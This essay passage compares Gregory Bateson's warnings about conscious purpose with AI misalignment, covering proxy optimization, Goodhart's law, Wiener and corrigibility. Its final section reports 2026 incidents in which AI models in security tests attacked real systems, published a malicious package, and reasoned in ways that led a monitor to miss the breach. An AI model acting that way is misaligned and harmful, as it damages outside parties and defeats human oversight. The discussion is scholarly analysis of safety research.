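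This is a stated objective that leaves things out, so it is much closer to the AI problem than a general worry about purpose is. However, the law may be less strict than Guddemi suggests. The American Law Institute's principles, which he quotes, would have a corporation do business "with a view to enhancing corporate profit and shareholder gain." Enhancing profit is a weaker demand than maximizing it, and leaves directors some discretion.

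Guddemi also explains why such an organization might not notice its mistakes. He measures power by who has to adapt to whom. Junior members of a company have to adapt to senior members much more than the reverse, so they learn to serve their seniors' purposes. The company then loses their independent thinking, although some of them may be well placed to see what it is neglecting. Similarly, he argues that as humans gain power over other species, they have less need to respond to them and so get less of the feedback that might make them change course.

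Guddemi tried to free the ecological argument from the idea that nature keeps itself in balance, which Bateson's word "homeostatic" suggests. He drew on the ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues, who describe ecosystems with several stable states and sudden shifts between them. Guddemi thinks such a world should baffle purposive minds even more than a balanced one would. That seems right, since someone who keeps changing one variable may see no response for years and then tip the whole system into another state.

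Guddemi also looked for the evidence about attention that the 1968 paper lacked. He cites the psychologist Bernard Baars, who compares conscious attention to a spotlight, and the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, who links the brain's left hemisphere with narrow attention aimed at getting things and its right hemisphere with broad watchfulness. Baars's work supports the claim that consciousness is selective, but it does not show that a purposeful person will miss feedback loops in particular, as Bateson's argument requires. McGilchrist's contrast comes closer to showing this, but Guddemi himself says that McGilchrist moves from surveying research to historical speculation.

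Mary Catherine Bateson wanted machines that could ask for the knowledge they lacked. Guddemi doubts knowledge would ever be enough, because nobody will be able to build a model that predicts what to do in every case. He quotes his teacher, the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who thought knowledge could never replace respect as a guide to dealing with ecosystems.

### Minds, double binds and conversation

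Dai Griffiths, writing in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, used a different part of Bateson's work in *Artificial Intelligence Seen Through the Lens of Bateson's Ecology of Mind*. In *Mind and Nature*, Bateson listed six criteria for a mind, including circular chains of cause and effect, and rules for processing information that can themselves change. Griffiths found that older AI programs, which followed rules written by programmers, fell short of these criteria. Neural networks came closer because their results change how they process information later, but they did so within a design that people had fixed.

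Griffiths understood why people worry about what a superhuman AI might do to its makers, but he thought Bateson's work pointed to the more immediate question of how AI changes humans' place among the other minds and machines they deal with. His test of mind has little bearing on whether a machine's goals are misaligned, because a machine could fail all six criteria and still pursue a harmful goal very effectively.

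Igor Kuvychko, a data scientist who works on software for semiconductor factories, is more optimistic. In a 2026 interview with the podcast That Business of Meaning, *Igor Kuvychko PhD on Bateson & AI*, he said that Bateson had taught him to step back and look at the larger system. When people ask him for a piece of software, he asks what they want it for, and then why they want that. Often they need something completely different. This is a practical remedy for misspecified objectives, and the closest any of these readers comes to the AI problem, but he drew it from Bateson's general habit of mind rather than from the warning about purpose.

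Kuvychko also applied the double bind, Bateson's term for a situation in which someone faces conflicting demands at different levels and cannot escape. He suggested that a strange answer from an AI model may result from conflicting instructions, and that designers should give the model a way to report the conflict. His example is a user who wants help designing a nuclear bomb from a model whose instructions forbid it. That is a conflict but hardly a double bind, since the model can refuse. In *Gregory Bateson and AI* (Kuvychko, 2026), he claims only that Bateson's vocabulary sharpens the questions about AI, not that Bateson solves its problems. *Speaking to No One* (2026) applies the same concept to users, who are in a bind because the chatbot keeps giving the signals of a relationship although nobody is there to take responsibility for one.

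Paul Pangaro's lecture slides *Cybernetics, AI, and Ethical Conversations* (2020) draw on the cyberneticians Gordon Pask and Heinz von Foerster and do not name Bateson. Pangaro blames current AI for the manipulation of attention and elections, among other harms, and wants designers to model their products on good conversation. He defines cybernetics as the art of acting with purpose and complains that because of AI "human purpose is lost," whereas Bateson thought people had too much purpose. Pangaro also adopts von Foerster's rule of always acting to increase the number of choices. Bateson might well have objected that this is one more quantity that people assume should always increase.

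### AI safety writing

People who work on AI safety seem to make little direct use of Bateson. A brief search of recent research papers and LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the field's discussion, found no AI safety text that applied his argument. The search did not cover the Alignment Forum or books on alignment, so it may well have missed some. Some of the strongest online claims that Bateson was prophetic about AI come from the website You On AI, whose book *Gregory Bateson — On AI* is labeled a simulation of thought by the AI model Opus 4.6.

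The closest match the search found was *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), which is about how organizations use machine learning, not about safety. It argues against optimizing because a system changes in response to the model people use on it, so today's best solution may not be the best tomorrow. It recommends what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or settling for a good enough solution. Bateson also opposed maximizing, but his reason was that too much of a good thing becomes toxic. The paper credits the idea to Simon and to Ashby, on whom Bateson relied in his essay on Bali, and mentions Bateson only in a list of cyberneticians.

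## Where does the comparison with misaligned AI hold, and where does it stretch the texts?

AI safety researchers seldom cite Bateson, but they have stated their problem precisely enough to compare with his. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who hands a task to a powerful machine but cannot list everything they care about. In the model, the world has several attributes, and the person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives the machine a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise that proxy.

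For example, suppose there are ten units to divide between a and b, so that a + b = 10. The person's true utility is √a + √b, and the machine's proxy is √a alone. As the machine raises a from 2 to 5, true utility rises from 4.24 to its maximum of 4.47, so anyone who stopped checking there would conclude that the proxy worked. But the proxy keeps rising with a, from 1.41 at a = 2 to 3.16 at a = 10, so the machine continues until b is 0 and true utility has fallen to 3.16.

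Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that ranks content for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two into the proxy. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same thing eventually happens whichever two of the four they choose.

They prove two general results. The first is that if the process settles down, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value, because the machine can trade whatever remains of it for a little more of something the proxy includes. The second, stronger result is that under a condition called compactness, pursuing any fixed proxy that leaves something out will eventually make the person worse off by any amount you name, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Compactness means, roughly, that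 you cannot keep changing the world in one direction forever without running out of resources or falling below whatever standard you set for it, however low.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted attribute may have little room to decrease. In the example above, b cannot go below zero. Someone who started with one unit of each good and left the other eight unused would have a true utility of 2, and the machine would raise it to 3.16. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound, even though a bad proxy can do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

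Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, is easier to state. It holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and any possible world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy will then eventually leave us worse off than doing nothing. The example meets this condition when it starts from a = 2, since no division with b at zero does better than 3.16. Actual Balance comes fairly close to assuming the conclusion, but it clarifies what someone has to believe to fear a proxy. Neth's result also covers only the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm will arrive.

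### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described a related problem in monetary policy in 1975. An observed statistical regularity, he wrote, tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen. In the most basic, the regressional variant, picking the highest scores on any imperfect measure also favors cases where error raised the score. In the extremal variant, pushing a measure to an extreme leads to conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Bateson's fable of the double-sized horse would illustrate this well.

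In the causal variant, intervening changes the relationship. For example, someone may use a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. In the adversarial variant, other people respond to the measure. In the usual story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding them. Bateson's bootleggers are a partial match, since they also adapted to a rule in a way lawmakers did not want, but they were evading a ban rather than gaming a measure.

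Building on this work, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, and that the objective never perfectly captures what the developer wants. The effect of heavy optimization then depends on the gap between the score and the real goal. If very large gaps are rarer than very large real successes, choosing the top scorers is still a good way to find good systems. If very large gaps are more common, most top scorers rank highly because of the gap, and further optimization becomes useless and then harmful.

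Nobody can tell in advance which situation they are in, because nobody can write down the true goal. Maier and colleagues therefore want to limit optimization, which developers could do by stopping training early or restricting what a model can represent. Their case for a limit is reasonable, but the proofs they rely on cover only particular families of probability distributions, and their claim that the harmful situation is a plausible default is informal. If developers can't locate the breaking point, they also can't tell whether a given limit is low enough.

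### What matches

Bateson described much the same pattern of pursuing one thing and neglecting what surrounds it. In the London lecture, he complained that medicine picks out a problem such as polio, solves it and moves on to cancer, and so ends up as "a bag of tricks," some of them very valuable, with little knowledge of the body as a connected system. In a 1969 paper he used Lake Erie as an example. People who think only of themselves or their organization decide that the lake is a good place for their waste, and forget that it is part of the wider system they live in. In terms of the proxy model, the score includes getting rid of waste but leaves out the lake.

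The two accounts also agree that a tolerable error becomes dangerous when someone has more power to act on it. Bateson thought people could get along quite well with mistaken ideas about their place in the world until they had technology effective enough to act on them. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, which is why they consider AI an especially critical case. Bateson was talking about a mistaken view of the world, though, while they are talking about a mistaken measure.

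Bateson denied that biology has monotone values, meaning values for which more is always better. This may be a closer match to misaligned AI than anything he wrote about conscious purpose. His objection is to the shape of the objective, so it applies to anything that maximizes, conscious or not, and directly to a proxy for which more is always better.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the person's true utility also rises with every attribute, so in their model too much of a is bad only because it uses up b. For Bateson, too much calcium is bad even if getting it uses up nothing else. Suppose the value of a nutrient is 10a − a², where a is the amount. The value is 16 when a is 2, 25 when a is 5, and 0 when a is 10, even though there is no shortage of any other good. A machine whose score is a will keep increasing a past 5, where the value is highest.

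This difference is fairly small. Neth points out that the first of the two theorems requires only that the proxy rise with everything it includes, while true utility can have any shape. Too much calcium is toxic because of its effects on other parts of the body, so a value with an optimum can often be redescribed as a trade-off with something omitted. Bateson's rule also applies to optimization itself, if Maier and colleagues are right that more optimization helps up to a point and then does harm.

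Neth's condition also resembles Bateson's picture of nature. It assumes that the present world is somewhat balanced and that we should not change it radically when we cannot measure everything that matters. Bateson assumed something similar about forests and societies. Both assumptions need checking, since plenty of things in the present world are not worth preserving.

### Perfect knowledge can still do harm

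Bateson blamed skewed perception, arguing that people who reason from a purpose notice only parts of a circuit and so damage the rest. But the machine in the example could measure b exactly at every moment and still reduce it to zero, because b does not affect its score. Better information might only help it do so sooner.

A defender of the comparison can reply that the designers have the skewed perception. Because they wanted a, they overlooked b, and they wrote an objective that also leaves b out. The machine then acts on their narrow view faster and more thoroughly than they could have. This is a good reply and probably describes some real cases.

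Bateson's theory of attention explains why people might overlook something, but an objective can be incomplete for other reasons. The designers of the ranking system know that community well-being matters, but they leave it out because it is extremely hard to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the causal variant of Goodhart's law does not require any uncertainty or misunderstanding of the relationships. The windmill builder's understanding of the wind may have been correct until the windmills went up.

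### Runaway without an objective

Bateson's other main danger, runaway, does not require an objective. Two rivals can escalate without optimizing a proxy if each answers the other a little more strongly. If they escalate by 20 percent a round, they will reach about six times their starting level after ten rounds. Populations can also explode without anyone intending it, and Bateson thought every species needed the capacity for such growth.

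In the square-root example, nothing accelerates. The machine moves a to 10 and stops, and the harm comes from where it stops, so someone looking for exponential growth would miss the problem.

However, the two can occur together, as when rivals trying to maximize their own prestige keep outdoing each other. Maier and colleagues describe a more modern loop. A recommendation system changes its users' behavior, which then changes the data the system learns from. If it rewards clicks, it may make people keener on clickbait and then learn from their clicks that they want more.

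Bateson's way of thinking is useful here because the basic proxy model treats the person's values as fixed while the machine works, and so leaves out this loop. Maier and colleagues mention the loop but leave it out of their main argument because they consider research on it too preliminary.

### Computers, companies and agents

In the AI safety argument, the machine is usually an agent with its own objective. Bateson treated a computer as one part of a larger circuit, so readers misinterpret his remarks if they take them to be about a computer with goals.

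The comparison with misaligned AI holds better for Bateson's account of companies. He described the company as an artificial, self-maximizing thing. It is also narrow by design, since its directors are supposed to consider only its purposes in the boardroom. The comparison doesn't require the company to be conscious. An AI system built to maximize a fixed score resembles this company much more than the computers Bateson discussed.

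But companies consist of people, and Bateson thought it a mercy that their wider concerns still influenced some decisions. A program that maximizes a score has no directors whose other concerns could influence its decisions. This makes it a purer case of what worried him, but he did not make the comparison himself.

A second reply draws on Bateson's rule that a mind includes whatever one needs to explain a piece of behavior. Some AI agents now work for many hours by trying something, checking the result and trying again. To explain what such an agent does in its twentieth hour, one needs to include the program, its instructions and the computers it is connected to, but perhaps hardly any human action since the start. The rule can therefore cover a machine that acts largely by itself, and Bateson thought that even a redwood forest or a coral reef had the general structure of a mind.

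### Can people control the machine?

People who work on alignment want AI systems to do what humans intend and to let humans correct or stop them. This sounds like the deliberate control that Bateson distrusted. In 1969 he said that perhaps there was no such thing as unilateral power, and that it was the idea of power that corrupted people.

Some alignment proposals are less one-sided than that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep gaining if they revise the proxy at regular intervals, so that it always counts what matters most at the time. The machine must not waste resources, prevent the revisions, or change the world faster than the person can react. The person is then part of a feedback loop and has to respond to what the machine has done. Bateson objected mainly to control that runs in one direction. He also said in 1966 that cybernetics might offer "a means of changing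 our philosophy of control," so he did not think people should simply give up.

Neth doubts that the proposal would work in practice. It requires people to know how much each attribute matters, and they were using a proxy because they could not measure that. Neth suggests a more modest approach, "chill optimization", in which people optimize the proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires only a rough sense of whether life is improving, although even that can be hard to get when effects are delayed.

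Bateson's DDT example shows another difficulty, that noticing a harm may not be enough to stop it when too many people have a reason to continue. By his account, some twenty years passed between scientists learning how toxic DDT was and the first real efforts to control it.

Some disagreement remains despite these replies. Someone still has to decide what the machine is for and when to revise its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that this person knows what they value, whereas Bateson doubted that people acting on conscious purposes saw enough to choose well. He gave alignment researchers a reason to be humble about the objectives they write, but little help in writing better ones.

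### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, who took part in the Macy conferences with Bateson, had already given a much more explicit warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the common belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them. Checkers programs that learned from past games could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Machines also work so fast that people may not understand what one is doing until it has finished.

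Wiener then imagined a machine that learns from war games when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game do not match what we want for our country, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything we care about, including national survival. In his more ordinary example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener advised making quite sure that the purpose we put into such a machine is the one we really want.

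All the main parts of the modern problem are here: a capable machine, a stated goal that differs from the real one, and harm that occurs before people can intervene. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that some passages overlap strongly with the forum's own discussions of AI risk.

Bateson's nearest equivalent is his 1966 complaint about governments that used computers to choose their foreign policy, but his worry was different from Wiener's. Wiener's war machine is dangerous even if only one country has one, because its rules for winning are wrong. In Bateson's case, the danger remains even if each government has entered its aims correctly, because each side's moves confirm the rules of a game that all of them should be trying to leave.

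Bateson and Wiener came closer to the worry about misaligned AI when they wrote about coupling. Wiener expected disasters wherever people couple two agencies that are "essentially foreign to each other." In the 1968 paper, Bateson illustrated this with Lewis Carroll's croquet game, in which Alice has a live flamingo for a mallet and a hedgehog for a ball. The game goes wrong because neither Alice nor the flamingo understands the other. But Bateson used the example to explain how people get along with their natural environment, while Wiener was writing about machines.

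### A case from 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The models were told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours a run, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task.

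Anthropic first said the models seemed to believe the real internet was part of a simulation. It later decided that their reasoning had been biased toward that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. In the worst incident, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers reran parts of this episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw individual results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize that a system was real.

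This looks much like Bateson's claim that purpose skews what reaches consciousness. But removing the context probably also removed the false statement that there was no internet access, so the comparison cannot show how much of the bias came from pursuing the task. Anthropic also did not find a definitive root cause in the training. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. This fits Bateson's point that more observations of the same kind will not correct a skewed sample.

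Another of the models recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. This resembles an incomplete objective more than a failure to see the world. But when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It apparently gave some weight to authorization, which a machine optimizing only for its score would not have done.
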